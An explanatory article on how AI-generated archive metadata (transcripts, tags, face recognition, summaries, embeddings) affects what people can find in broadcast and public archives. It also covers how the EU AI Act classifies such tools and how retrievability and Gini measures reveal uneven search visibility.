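# How AI-generated metadata shapes what people can find in broadcast and public archives

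## What archive metadata is and how AI produces it

Archive metadata is the information an archive keeps about each item it holds, such as a television programme, a single news segment, a photograph or a document. It records what the item is, when it dates from, who appears in it, what it concerns and who may use it. For most of their history, broadcasters, national libraries and public record offices relied on trained staff to describe items one at a time. In 2007, a Vienna seminar held by FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, included early demonstrations of automatic cataloguing and face recognition. Bazán-Gil (2023) recounts in *Artificial intelligence applications in media archives* that numerous archives had AI systems in production by the federation's 2023 seminar in Dublin. These systems now transcribe speech, read captions, recognise faces, pick out names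 and write summaries.

The Vanderbilt Television News Archive, at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, has recorded US national news since August 1968. By June 2022 it had accumulated 62,000 hours, which would take almost thirty years to watch at forty hours a week. A researcher who wants one report on a shipyard strike therefore types words into a search page. *Responsible AI at the Vanderbilt Television News Archive* (Anderson and Duran, 2024) explains that this page searches the archive's metadata rather than the recordings. A video file stores pixel values and sound samples, so a search for "strike" cannot match the report until a person or program writes down what it contains.

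Archives often store recordings and their descriptions in separate systems. In *Dialogues with Audiovisual Archives*, staff at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's broadcast heritage, told Taurino that they manage media and metadata separately and link the two with a unique identifier. An hour of 4K video takes up about a terabyte, while descriptions of millions of items take up very little space. So a report can survive in perfect condition while its catalogue entry gives only a channel, a date and a time. Staff at the National Library of Sweden told Taurino that audiovisual records often contain little more than that. People can find such a report if they know its date, but not if they know only its subject.

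### Descriptions, tags and the index

Descriptive metadata records what an item is about and who or what appears in it. A single piece of it, such as a subject, name or place, is a tag. Technical metadata records the file's format, length, location and checksum, a short code computed from the file that lets staff detect damage. Rights metadata records who owns the copyright and who may watch. AI tagging mostly produces descriptive metadata, but AI can also help with decisions about rights and access. At the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, which the Library of Congress runs with the Boston broadcaster GBH, cataloguers use machine transcripts to look for copyrighted poems and music and for sensitive personal information. What they find determines which items the archive can put online, according to King, Mango and colleagues (2026) in *Outside the Black Box*.

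Cataloguers can describe an item in their own words or choose tags from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms. Free wording is flexible, but one cataloguer may write "shootings" where another writes "gun crime", and a search for either term misses items described with the other. A fixed list makes both cataloguers use the same term, but a subject missing from the list has no tag. *Metadata Matters* (Duran and Ravinutala, 2026) presents Vanderbilt's rebuilt database, which uses Media Topics, the subject list of the International Press Telecommunications Council.

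A search system looks up queries in an index instead of scanning every description. Much like the index at the back of a book, it lists the items whose metadata contains each word or tag. The details vary a good deal between systems. The default search that the Vanderbilt University Library documented before the archive relaunched its site in 2026 returned any item containing at least one of the words typed and ranked the results by how often those words occurred in the title and abstract. A search for "strawberry festival" returned 1,608 clips.

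Precision and recall measure how accurately a system applies a tag. Suppose an archive holds 100 news segments about floods, and a system tags 80 segments "floods", 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of tagged items that are tagged correctly, here 60 of 80, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of relevant items that received the tag, here 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. A researcher who selects the tag will soon notice the 20 wrongly tagged segments but will have no sign that 40 others are missing. Many systems give each tag a confidence score and keep only tags above a threshold. Raising the threshold typically increases precision and lowers recall. A stricter setting might tag only 50 segments, 48 of them correctly, which raises precision to 96 per cent and lowers recall to 48 per cent.

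Describing recordings well by hand is slow. At Vanderbilt, a fully trained abstractor needed six to eight hours for each hour of news. The archive adds three and a half hours of evening news every day, so keeping up takes 21 to 28 hours of skilled work a day. By 2018 it had two people writing abstracts full time and about 3,000 episodes waiting. Anderson and Duran considered hiring more staff, found it too expensive, and concluded that automation was their only remaining option. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting has more than 271,000 digitised items and the equivalent of two full-time cataloguers.

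### From recording to catalogue entry

A full processing chain has about eight steps, and few archives run all of them. The National Library of Sweden runs a short version on broadcast news. Its archive receives everything that Swedish radio and television broadcast, along with catalogue data bought from the news agency TT. That data includes a plot description for a feature film, but for the news programme *Rapport* it gave only the word "news". Experienced cataloguers therefore spent up to one working day a week listening to selected bulletins and typing up the stories, or reworking summaries from the broadcasters' websites. Toftgård and Rende (2026), in *Using AI to Improve Metadata in the Swedish Audio-visual Archive*, describe the system that the library's data lab, KBLab, built to take over that job.

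Speech recognition comes first, turning sound into text, usually with time codes. KBLab's model, KB-Whisper, is a version of OpenAI's Whisper, which cuts audio into 30-second pieces, turns each into a chart of how strong every pitch is at every moment, and predicts the words from the chart. OpenAI trained its large model on 680,000 hours of speech, only 2,119 of them Swedish. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025) describes how KBLab continued the training on more than 50,000 hours of Swedish from subtitled television, YouTube, parliamentary debates and dialect recordings. The paper compares the two models by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. On three test sets, KBLab's best model scored between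 4.1 and 5.4 per cent, against 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for OpenAI's. The test sets consist mostly of short recorded sentences, so error rates may well be higher for a live bulletin with street noise and overlapping voices.

A transcript with a very low word error rate can still cause problems, because the measure counts every word equally. For example, a reporter might say that a factory in Ljungby, a town in southern Sweden, will close, while the transcript has Lundby, a district of Gothenburg. If that is the only error in a five-minute report of perhaps 700 words, the word error rate is about 0.14 per cent.

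Text recognition, which extracts the words shown in video frames, might have caught the error, since a caption may spell the place correctly. King and colleagues point out that nobody, human or machine, can get the spelling of a proper name from sound alone. At Vanderbilt, some names never reach the transcript because the network showed them only in a graphic. To find frames containing opening slates, captions and credits, the American Archive's partners at Brandeis University trained an image classifier on more than 100,000 labelled stills in 18 categories. Recognising letters in a degraded analogue picture is harder than finding the frames, and as of early 2026 the archive's cataloguers were still typing in the names themselves while they tested a tool to extract them. The Swedish workflow has no text recognition step, so it would not flag "Lundby" before a person sees the result.

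Name detection finds likely names in text from either source and labels each as a person, place or organisation. It would correctly mark Lundby as a place. Vanderbilt used a detector from Amazon to give untitled segments titles in the house style, such as "California / Earthquake / FEMA". A script ranked the names in each transcript by frequency and joined the top ones together. The first result was almost always the reporter, whose name tends to come up several times in a story, so the staff added a filter with a list of known reporters. They had no similar fix for the many reports about a topic such as gun violence or climate change. A topic is not a name, and the reporter may never say it aloud, so name detection misses it however well it works.

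Entity linking uses the text around a name to match it to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata, the open database that serves Wikipedia, and outputs that entry's identifier. Variant spellings of one person's name can then lead to the same entry. McConnachie and Tarran (2026) report in *BFI National Archive* that the British Film Institute's national archive has been testing two programs together, one that finds names in transcripts and subtitles and another that matches them to Wikidata. In the invented case, the linker would attach the entry for the district of Gothenburg. The misheard word would then be a well-formed reference to a real place and would look the same in the database as a correct one.

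Face recognition works from the picture, so errors in the transcript don't affect it, but it makes errors of its own. The software reduces each face in a frame to a set of measurements and compares these with a reference set, which the archive assembles from portraits of known people. If the best match scores above a threshold, the software outputs that person's name. The Swiss broadcaster RTS used a reference set of 5,000 Swiss public figures and kept matches above 85 per cent reliability, according to Bazán-Gil. The Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision used a threshold of 90 per cent. Its system recognised three out of four individuals and could tag up to half of the faces in a programme, because a strict threshold leaves more faces untagged. Someone outside the reference set gets no tag or, worse, the name of a lookalike. Vanderbilt shelved its plan to use face recognition for fear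 of misidentifying people and of exposing private individuals in the background of news footage.

Image description also starts from frames or video, and produces text, either a list of objects and logos or sentences describing each shot. The British Film Institute gave Google's Gemini Pro examples of the institute's cataloguing and asked it to write entries and shot lists for films in the collection. McConnachie and Tarran call the results promising. The work was still an experiment in March 2026, and the institute wants to repeat it with open models it can run on its own network.

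Next, a language model writes a short summary. In Sweden, it works only from the transcript. The choice of model depended on transcript length. Google's Gemma 2 could take in about ten minutes of transcribed speech, while the small, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could handle up to an hour and a half. The summary would describe a factory closure in Lundby in a fluent sentence, without the hesitations or odd spellings that sometimes reveal a bad transcript.

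The summary matters more in Sweden than it would elsewhere because the library lacks the capacity to store every transcript and puts only the summary into its catalogue. Toftgård and Rende consider a summary good enough if it mentions a majority of the broadcast's subjects, since users can still check the original. A summary of a bulletin with twelve stories could therefore mention only seven. Those seven would become easier to find by subject, but the other five would remain as hard to find as they were when the entry read "news".

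Cataloguers choose which programmes to process and can check the finished text on an administration page before they paste it into the catalogue with a note that AI generated it. The library's stated goal is for staff only to pick the programmes and for the summaries to enter the catalogue automatically. In March 2026 this was still a plan, because the library first wanted to see better results from separate instructions for each programme and from a larger model, Gemma 3. Which errors cataloguers can catch depends on what they compare the summary with. They can quickly spot a missing story or garbled formatting by checking the programme's opening headlines, but to catch the Lundby error they would have to know about the closure already or listen to the report.

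The last step, which the Swedish workflow does not include, produces embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, computed so that similar things get similar numbers. The search system converts the query in the same way and returns the items with the closest numbers, so a search for "plant closures" can find a report whose description says that a factory will shut. Archives call this semantic search. Fry (2026), in *Archive meets the algorithm*, describes why it appeals to BBC Motion Gallery, which licenses footage from more than a million hours of BBC recordings. A sports star may appear in entertainment interviews and news reports as well as match footage, and conventional searches tend to overlook those other appearances. Errors in a text also affect its embedding. The Ljungby report would probably be placed a little closer to stories about Gothenburg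 than it should be, and users would see no word in the results that explained why.

### Where archives use these systems

The Vanderbilt Television News Archive has gone further than most archives. Its staff transcribed 62,000 hours of recordings in roughly four months, using speech recognition adapted with near-perfect sample transcripts from each US presidency from Richard Nixon's to Donald Trump's. Duran and Ravinutala describe a database of one million news stories and half a million commercial breaks that now includes transcripts and AI-generated titles and descriptions. The archive opened its new website on 18 May 2026.

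France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, built its system, medIAenrich, with the engineering school Télécom SudParis. The software analyses picture, sound and subtitles together and returns a summary, chapters, faces, logos, objects and on-screen text. In March 2026 the company announced that it would offer the services to the other members of the European Broadcasting Union (Jouinot, 2026, *medIAenrich*). If many of them adopt the services, the same weakness in one set of models could appear in archives across Europe.

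Public records offices are moving more slowly on their main catalogues. According to its public inventory of AI projects, updated in February 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) uses AI-generated tags for about two million digital records to feed recommendations in its museum. NARA is still piloting automatic descriptions for the public catalogue, summaries of digital objects and semantic search.

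There are many smaller projects. At FIAT/IFTA's *Media Management Seminar 2025* in Cardiff, the Finnish broadcaster Yle presented automatic summaries of radio programmes, Japan's NHK showed a system that assigns topic labels to news scripts, and the Flemish archive institute meemoo reported on face recognition for regional broadcasters. Such seminars attract archives that have something to show, so these examples are weak evidence of what other archives do. The Dutch institute began testing speech recognition in 2012, and ten years later most of its metadata was still not produced automatically. The GDELT Project has worked on a much larger scale. For its *Television News Visual Explorer*, a research tool for the Internet Archive's collection of television news, it ran every uncaptioned broadcast in the collection since 2001 through a Google speech model. The model transcribed 5.15 million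 broadcasts from 237 channels, or 2.85 million hours, into 17 billion words.

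## The argument that tagging is low risk

Archives that adopt these systems rarely regard them as dangerous. Their reasons appear piecemeal in lobbying statements, lab reports and compliance plans. Put together, they form a low-risk argument with five premises:

1. Tagging leaves the content of an item unaltered.
2. What the public can learn from the archive therefore stays the same.
3. Machine tags are at least as good as the realistic alternative, which is sparse human tags or none.
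4. People can see and correct errors, because the original remains.
5. Any remaining effect stays inside the archive.

Defenders of this argument conclude that AI tagging needs only light oversight. Their premises support one another, so refuting one is not enough to defeat the argument. If tagging does change what people learn, defenders can reply that the change is for the better, since the alternative was hardly any tags. If some tags are wrong, they can reply that people can correct them and that any uncorrected mistakes affect only a catalogue.

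Premise 1 is true. Software that transcribes or tags a programme reads the file or a copy of it and writes its output to a database. Even if everything it wrote there were wrong, the recordings would be unchanged. An archive can confirm this by comparing a file's checksum before and after tagging.

The "therefore" in premise 2 is less secure, because "can learn" has two meanings. It can cover anything the archive holds and lets a person watch, however long it takes to find, and tagging doesn't change that. It can also cover only what a few hours of searching is likely to turn up. Nobody can watch the whole of a collection like Vanderbilt's, so researchers there depend on search, and archives expect tagging to affect what it turns up. In its goals for AI, NARA (2024) listed generating metadata and descriptions as a way to improve digital public access. A careful defender would therefore weaken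 premise 2 to say that tagging makes nothing harder to learn than before.

### The case for light oversight

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the alliance of Europe's public broadcasters, made this case to lawmakers while they were negotiating the EU's AI Act. In its statement *AI Act* (9 September 2022), it objected to a proposal to class as high-risk all systems that identify or categorise people by biometric data, such as faces and voices. The EBU warned that so broad a rule could catch "benign AI systems", such as software that suggests tags for archiving, attributes footage to celebrities or politicians by face or voice, or identifies monuments. It feared that broadcasters using these systems might face an undue burden.

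The EBU's choice of word is understandable. A minister who appears at a televised press conference has already been publicly identified, so tagging the footage with her name reveals nothing new about her. If the software confuses two ministers, an archivist only has to close the wrong clip, whereas a police force using the same matching technique may arrest the wrong person.

Oversight also takes time that archives do not have. If the few cataloguers at the American Archive of Public Broadcasting also had to test and document an AI system, they would describe fewer programmes. Rules that delayed tagging by a year would keep a backlog like Vanderbilt's out of reach for another year, and that delay would also harm people, even if nobody could identify them.

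At the National Library of Sweden, Toftgård and Rende decided that how good AI-generated metadata has to be depends on its use. Even with carefully written instructions, their small language model sometimes followed the specified summary format exactly and sometimes departed from it. Their summaries help people search the archive and find the original broadcast, so they could be more lenient towards small errors than if users had no access to the original. A note also tells readers that AI wrote the summary and that they should check it.

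This reasoning is sound for a reader who has found the right entry. Someone who reads that a factory in Lundby will close can play the bulletin and hear the reporter say Ljungby. It is less clear how the reasoning applies to someone who searches for Ljungby and gets no result. Toftgård and Rende list as open questions who is responsible for an imperfect summary and whether staff should correct the mistakes.

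### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems enter that class because they are safety components of regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. The rest enter through the AI Act's *Annex III*, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
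- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the uses that lawmakers named count as high risk. Under employment, for instance, the list includes software that filters job applications. The list has no entry for archives, libraries or cataloguing. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a search tool built to help judges research the facts of a case is on the list, but a public archive's catalogue does not become high risk because a judge consults it. Transcribing a bulletin, tagging its subjects and summarising it therefore fall outside the high-risk class in almost every archive.

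People sometimes use a faulty argument from the AI Act to reach the same conclusion. *Article 6* lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. *Recital 53* gives file handling as an example of preparatory work, including indexing, searching, text and speech processing, and linking data to other sources. This closely resembles an archive's processing chain, so an archivist could easily take it as official confirmation that tagging is harmless.

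But these exceptions apply only to systems already in a listed area. Lawmakers had in mind something like an immigration office that indexes visa files, an example the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discusses in detail. Under the exception, software may scan the files, convert them to text, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It no longer qualifies if it hides documents, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or labels some as more useful than others. The Commission also accepts that changing metadata can be a narrow procedural task, unless it involves a value judgement that matters to the decision.

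*How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?*, a flowchart by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has users first pick the listed area that their system belongs to. Those who pick "none of the above" skip the question of whether the system could seriously harm anyone. The flowchart dates from July 2025, before the amendments, but the order of these steps has not changed. Most catalogue tagging therefore falls outside the high-risk rules without any assessment of its effects.

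Policymakers seem to have given the subject little thought. Breemen and Breemen (2025), in *'Slow libraries' and 'Cultural AI'*, note that a 2023 briefing for the European Parliament on AI and cultural heritage mentions cataloguing only in passing. They doubt that the high-risk categories are directly relevant to culture, but they think AI in libraries and archives can still affect fundamental rights. They connect the values at stake with freedom of expression and the right to take part in cultural life.

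### Faces and voices

Face recognition is different, because biometrics is a listed area. The Act covers "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An archive does this when it matches faces in old news footage against a set of portraits. In the European Commission's draft, the first example of a high-risk system under this heading is face or voice recognition that identifies selected individuals, such as public figures, in media archives. The same example appears on the Commission's *Biometrics* page, part of its help desk for the Act. The Commission therefore considers one of the uses that the EBU had called benign to be high-risk.

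This was a change from earlier advice to the sector. DEN's *What does the European AI Act mean for cultural organizations?* (2025), a guide from a Dutch body that advises cultural institutions, classed most of their AI uses as low or minimal risk. Its example of a possible exception was a system that recognises visitors' faces, and it did not mention faces in the collection.

Having editors check the matches does not change the classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An archive might still invoke one of the four exceptions by arguing that attaching a name is a narrow procedural task. The Commission wants providers to read the exceptions narrowly, and none applies to a system that profiles people by evaluating personal aspects such as their behaviour or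 interests. Simply naming a politician does not look like profiling, so the argument has some chance. Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified registration but still requires it.

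The boundaries produce odd results for historical collections because, in the Commission's view, biometric data cannot concern the dead. If a program recognised two politicians in a 1985 bulletin, only the recognition of the one still alive would count as biometric identification. Since the same program would process both faces, the archive would presumably have to treat the whole system as high-risk. Recognising logos, clothing or objects falls outside the category, as does sorting people by age or gender. A system intended to infer ethnic origin from faces would be high-risk under a separate entry on biometric categorisation.

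The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to a compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in its companion text, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, so if the final version appears on time, an archive that uses face recognition will have about a year to prepare.

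### How public archives class their own tools

In memorandum M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget uses the term "high-impact AI" for AI that could have significant impacts when deployed, and requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for it. The office introduces the rule by noting that the government's daily actions and decisions have consequences for the public. As in Europe, the rule is modeled on decisions that affect people.

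NARA (2025) stated in its plan for complying with the memorandum that none of its AI uses met the definition of high-impact AI and that, given its mission, it did not expect many future uses to. By that classification, its tools for describing records are not high-impact. NARA's internal guidance still requires staff to review whatever its approved generative assistant produces. Even without the high-impact label, NARA clearly expects some of its catalogue tools to make a difference to the public. It says its semantic search pilot is meant to give researchers faster and more comprehensive results.

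The National Archives of Australia (2026) makes a similar distinction. It states that it does not use AI in any decision-making process or public interaction, and it lists transcription, text summaries and the extraction of descriptions as internal uses. Premise 5 expresses much the same view, which is natural for staff who regard descriptions as working material. But if an extracted description ends up in a public catalogue, readers will rely on it even if they never deal with a machine directly.

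### One person or a million searches

European and American rules both work best for harm to an identifiable person. Suppose face recognition confuses a shopkeeper with a convicted fraudster and the archive publishes the tag, seriously harming him. He can discover the error, complain and demand a correction, and a regulator can ask how likely the mistake was and how bad its consequences were. The AI Act defines risk the same way, as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

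A small shift in search results matters more when it is repeated across many searches. For example, an archive might hold 2,000 reports about factory closures, half featuring company spokespeople and half featuring union officials. Suppose the tagging system identifies the subject in 90 per cent of the company reports but only 70 per cent of the union reports, perhaps because it misses more in noisy recordings made at factory gates. It correctly tags 900 company reports and 700 union reports, so union reports make up 43.75 per cent of the tagged set instead of half.

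If the search page shows ten reports drawn evenly from that set, the average user sees 4.4 union reports instead of 5. No user would notice the difference or lose anything worth complaining about. Over a million searches, though, union reports appear 625,000 fewer times than they would with even tagging. An assessor who looks at one user at a time would multiply an almost certain harm by its tiny severity and get a risk close to zero. The assessor would have to look at all the searches together to see that one side of an industrial dispute had become less visible.

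The legal tests are poorly suited to identifying this. The exceptions in Article 6 depend on whether a system materially influences the outcome of a decision, and here there is no decision to influence. Annex III does include systems for influencing elections or voting behaviour, but only if that is their intended purpose, and no archive tags its news bulletins for that reason. Breemen and Breemen make a related point about groups, contrasting the focus on the individual they see in European policy with a community's view of the world, as in Indigenous peoples' claims to govern data collectively.

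European lawmakers acknowledge aggregate harm in a recital to the July amendments, where they write that very large online platforms and search engines could cause "complex and large societal harms". They leave the initial assessment to a separate law on digital services, which is meant for companies with far greater reach than a broadcaster's archive.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving archives out. Every change to a search page shifts somebody's results a little, and no regulator could examine them all. Government supervision of how a public broadcaster's archive describes strikes or elections might be more dangerous than the errors it was meant to catch. In the example, both kinds of report are also much easier to find than when their entries said only "news". Errors may also cancel out, if the system disadvantages unions on one subject and companies on another. This last argument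 depends on the errors not leaning in a consistent direction, and a single model repeats the same weakness through the whole collection, whereas cataloguers' habits differ.

The two kinds of harm can also overlap. In a public records office, one missing tag can keep a person from finding the document that would prove a pension claim. This is serious harm to an individual, but like aggregate harm it can go unnoticed, because the person may conclude that the document does not exist.

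### Evidence that would test the other premises

An archive could test premise 2 by running a fixed set of searches, preferably ones that real users typed, against its old descriptions and then against the same descriptions with machine tags added. Comparing the results that people are likely to look at would show which items had become easier or harder to find, which researchers call a change in retrievability. The comparison would support the premise if few items became harder to find, or if the losses were spread evenly. It would count against the premise if the items that dropped out of those results had something in common, such as a regional accent or a type of speaker.

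Testing premise 3 requires comparing cataloguers' descriptions, machine descriptions and any earlier entries for the same items. The archive would have to measure precision and recall separately for each subject and group of people, because a respectable overall figure, such as the 80 per cent recall in the factory example, can hide poor results for some of them. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, since almost any summary improves on a Swedish entry that reads "news", but it may not improve on an abstract that a trained person at Vanderbilt spent hours writing.

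Even if the comparison clearly favored AI tagging, it would support only part of the conclusion, because premise 3 is a reason to use AI tagging but not in itself a reason to supervise it lightly. To decide on oversight, an archive has to compare tags that somebody samples and checks with tags that nobody checks. It needs to know how many errors a modest check would catch and how many hours the check would take.

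To test premise 4, staff could watch a random sample of tagged items, list the errors, and check how many had already been corrected and how quickly. They would need to count missing tags separately from wrong ones, because users can report a wrong tag when they see it but are unlikely to notice a missing one. Staff review would need the same test, since people who approve machine output also overlook mistakes. A log with few corrections would be weak evidence by itself, because it could mean either that the tags are good or that nobody is checking them.

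Testing premise 5 requires following items after they leave the archive. For instance, sales records at BBC Motion Gallery from before and after a change in search could show whether different clips now reach new programmes. Citations in historical research and copies of an archive's tags in other databases could serve the same purpose. It is harder to find out whether any of this affects what people believe about the past. That would take an experiment in which groups of people research the same event in the same collection, with each group's search using different descriptions, and then write down what they think happened.

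## How descriptions decide what a search returns

A search page typically shows about ten results, and the search system uses the archive's descriptions to pick them. A better description for one item can therefore push another off the page. This means tagging can make some things harder to learn than before, contrary to the careful form of premise 2.

### From a query to ten results

When someone types "shipyard strike" into a broadcast archive's search page, a keyword system first looks up the two words in its index and keeps the items whose metadata contains both or, on some sites, either one. AI-generated metadata adds words to that index. A transcript adds every word the software recognised, a summary adds a few sentences, and a tag can add a word that nobody in the programme said. If the reporter spoke only of "the yard" and "the walkout", and no tag or summary supplies the usual terms,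 the system drops the report at this step and ranking cannot bring it back.

A search can also match a tag from a controlled vocabulary through the broader terms above it. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of colonial-era photographs in Frankfurt whose keywords form a hierarchy of up to six levels. A photograph tagged "sisal agave" also turns up under the broader term "fibre-yielding plants", alongside pictures of cotton and kapok. A missing tag matters more where a site offers tags as filters, because ticking "labour disputes" removes every item without that tag, however well its transcript matches the query.

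Next the system ranks the candidates. BM25, a widely used formula, scores each item on each query word and adds up the scores. A word counts for more if few items in the collection contain it and if it appears often in the item's text, though each repetition adds less than the one before. It counts for less if the text is long. AI metadata changes all three quantities. In a search for "strike", a summary that uses the word four times moves its item up, while a transcript that mentions it once in 3,000 words adds little to its item's score.

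Adding machine transcripts to an archive can also change the ranking of items whose own descriptions stay the same, because BM25 gives rarer words more weight. The weight is roughly the logarithm of the total number of items divided by the number that contain the word. In an archive of 100,000 items, of which 100 have "shipyard" in a hand-written abstract, the word's weight is ln(1,000), or 6.9. If machine transcripts raise the number of items containing it to 2,000, the weight falls to ln(50), or 3.9. In a search for "shipyard strike", reports that match only "shipyard" will then lose ground to reports that match only "strike", unless "strike" has become more common by at least the same factor.

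Embedding search represents the query and each description as lists of numbers, multiplies the corresponding numbers, and adds the products to get a score. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers without a readable meaning, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the first stands for labour disputes and the second for ships, the query might be (0.8, 0.6). A summary that reads "Shipyard workers walk out over pay" might become (0.7, 0.7), which scores 0.56 + 0.42 = 0.98. If the summary of the same report reads "Workers gather at a gate", it might become (0.9, 0.1) and score 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. With the second summary, the report falls below every item that scores between 0.78 and 0.98. Embedding search can rank the whole collection, so the report isn't excluded, but it may be in 4,000th place.

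Features that have little to do with meaning affect these scores too. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests on embedding search models, also called dense retrievers. The models gave higher scores to short documents, to documents with the matching passage near the start, and to those that repeated a name or used the query's exact words, even if the answer was missing. When an artificial document combined several of these features but lacked the answer, the models chose the document containing the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. A short AI summary that opens with its main subject has some of these advantages over a long transcript that reaches the subject after ten minutes.

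*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) reports that, when a question has several right answers, embedding models score passages containing a common, well-known answer above passages with a rarer or more recent one. Someone who asks an archive which strikes closed the docks would probably see the famous strike first, even if the archive had described a lesser-known one equally well.

### Retrievability and the Gini coefficient

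Azzopardi and Vinay introduced a way to measure such effects in *Retrievability* (2008). Researchers usually evaluate a search system by taking a query and judging its results. Azzopardi and Vinay instead take a document and count how often it comes up over a large set of queries:

r(d) = Σ o(q) × f(k, c), summed over all queries q

Here o(q) is the weight of a query, k is the rank of document d in the results for that query, and c is the cutoff, the number of results a user is willing to look at. The function f equals 1 if the document ranks within the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The weights let common queries count for more. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023), for example, weights each query by the number of users who issued it.

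The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, then summarises how unequally retrievability is spread. It is 0 if every item has the same score and approaches 1 if a single item in a large collection has all of it. To calculate it, sort the N items from the lowest score to the highest and number them i = 1 to N:

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(i) ÷ (N × Σ r(i))

According to *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024), the search system that spreads retrievability most evenly by the Gini coefficient generally also does so by economists' other measures of inequality.

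Suppose an archive has five programmes, A to E, and receives 20 equally likely queries, and only the first result for each query counts. Before tagging, E has a rich description and comes first for 12 queries, while A never comes first. The archive then either gives all five programmes equally good tags or uses software that works well only on D and E, which already had good descriptions.

| Programme | r before tagging | r after even tagging | r after enriching only D and E |
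|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

For the first column, the sum is (−4 × 0) + (−2 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (2 × 5) + (4 × 12) = 56, and dividing by 5 × 20 gives 0.56. With only five programmes, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.8. The archive did not change any programme in either case. Tagging the programmes evenly made the collection as a whole much more accessible, while tagging them unevenly made B impossible to find.

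The total stays at 20 because each of the 20 queries has one first place. An item can gain a place only if another loses one. Even when tagging went well, D lost one place and E lost six, so premise 2 is false if read strictly. A defender could still accept these losses, since E had far more than its share and other queries still return it.

A better defence is that searches in real archives often have room for more results. If eight of the 20 queries had returned nothing before tagging, new tags could have added results to those eight without displacing anything. This must happen often in a catalogue where thousands of entries read only "news". Displacement becomes more of a problem as descriptions multiply and most queries return more results than anyone will look at. The cutoff matters for the same reason. If users always looked at five results and every query returned all five programmes,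 each programme would score 20 and the Gini coefficient would be 0 in all three columns.

### What a library loses without its tags

The best evidence of how tags affect keyword searches comes from libraries, where cataloguers tag items with subject headings from a controlled vocabulary. By the early 2000s, at least one academic library had received a suggestion to remove the headings from its catalogue because users hardly ever searched for them directly. In *What Have We Got to Lose?*, Gross and Taylor (2005) examined how many results of ordinary keyword searches depended on the headings.

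Researchers took every tenth unique search from a week's log at Winthrop University in South Carolina, 227 in all, and ran them in the University of Pittsburgh's catalogue of more than three million titles. They discarded 32 searches that found nothing and nine that found more than 10,000 records. For the other 186, they counted the records in which at least one of the search words appeared only in a subject heading. "Metal sculpture" returned 19 records, of which seven would have disappeared without the headings. On average, a search would have lost 35.9 per cent of its results, and the median loss was 30.2 per cent. Almost a third of the searches would have lost at least half.

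Some searches would have lost far more results than others. "Businesswomen" would have lost 171 of its 173 results and "divorced people" 51 of 55, whereas "Mozart" would have lost about 50 of 510 and "Nader" two of 209. Searches for names generally lost a smaller share than searches for topics, since a book about a person usually has the name in its title, while a book about businesswomen may never use the word in its catalogue record. An archive that relies on transcripts and name detection could likewise make people easier to find than topics.

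Tags matter less when the index contains more text. After Pittsburgh added tables of contents and summaries to many records, Gross and Taylor repeated their study with a colleague in 2015. Hider's *The Search Value Added by Professional Indexing to a Bibliographic Database* (2017) reports that their new average loss was 27.0 per cent and the median 17.6. Hider also ran 63 topic searches on an Australian education database, with and without its subject index, and found the same average loss.

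Hider notes that these counts include irrelevant results and treat each search as a user's only attempt, although someone who finds little will often try other words. He later ran a stronger test with Mitchell and Parkes, reported in *Measuring the value of professional indexing*. They gave four experienced searchers the same 48 topics, taken from real requests to an education library. For each topic, they randomly assigned each searcher either the full database or a copy without subject indexing. The searchers could take as long as they liked and spent more than 200 hours in total.

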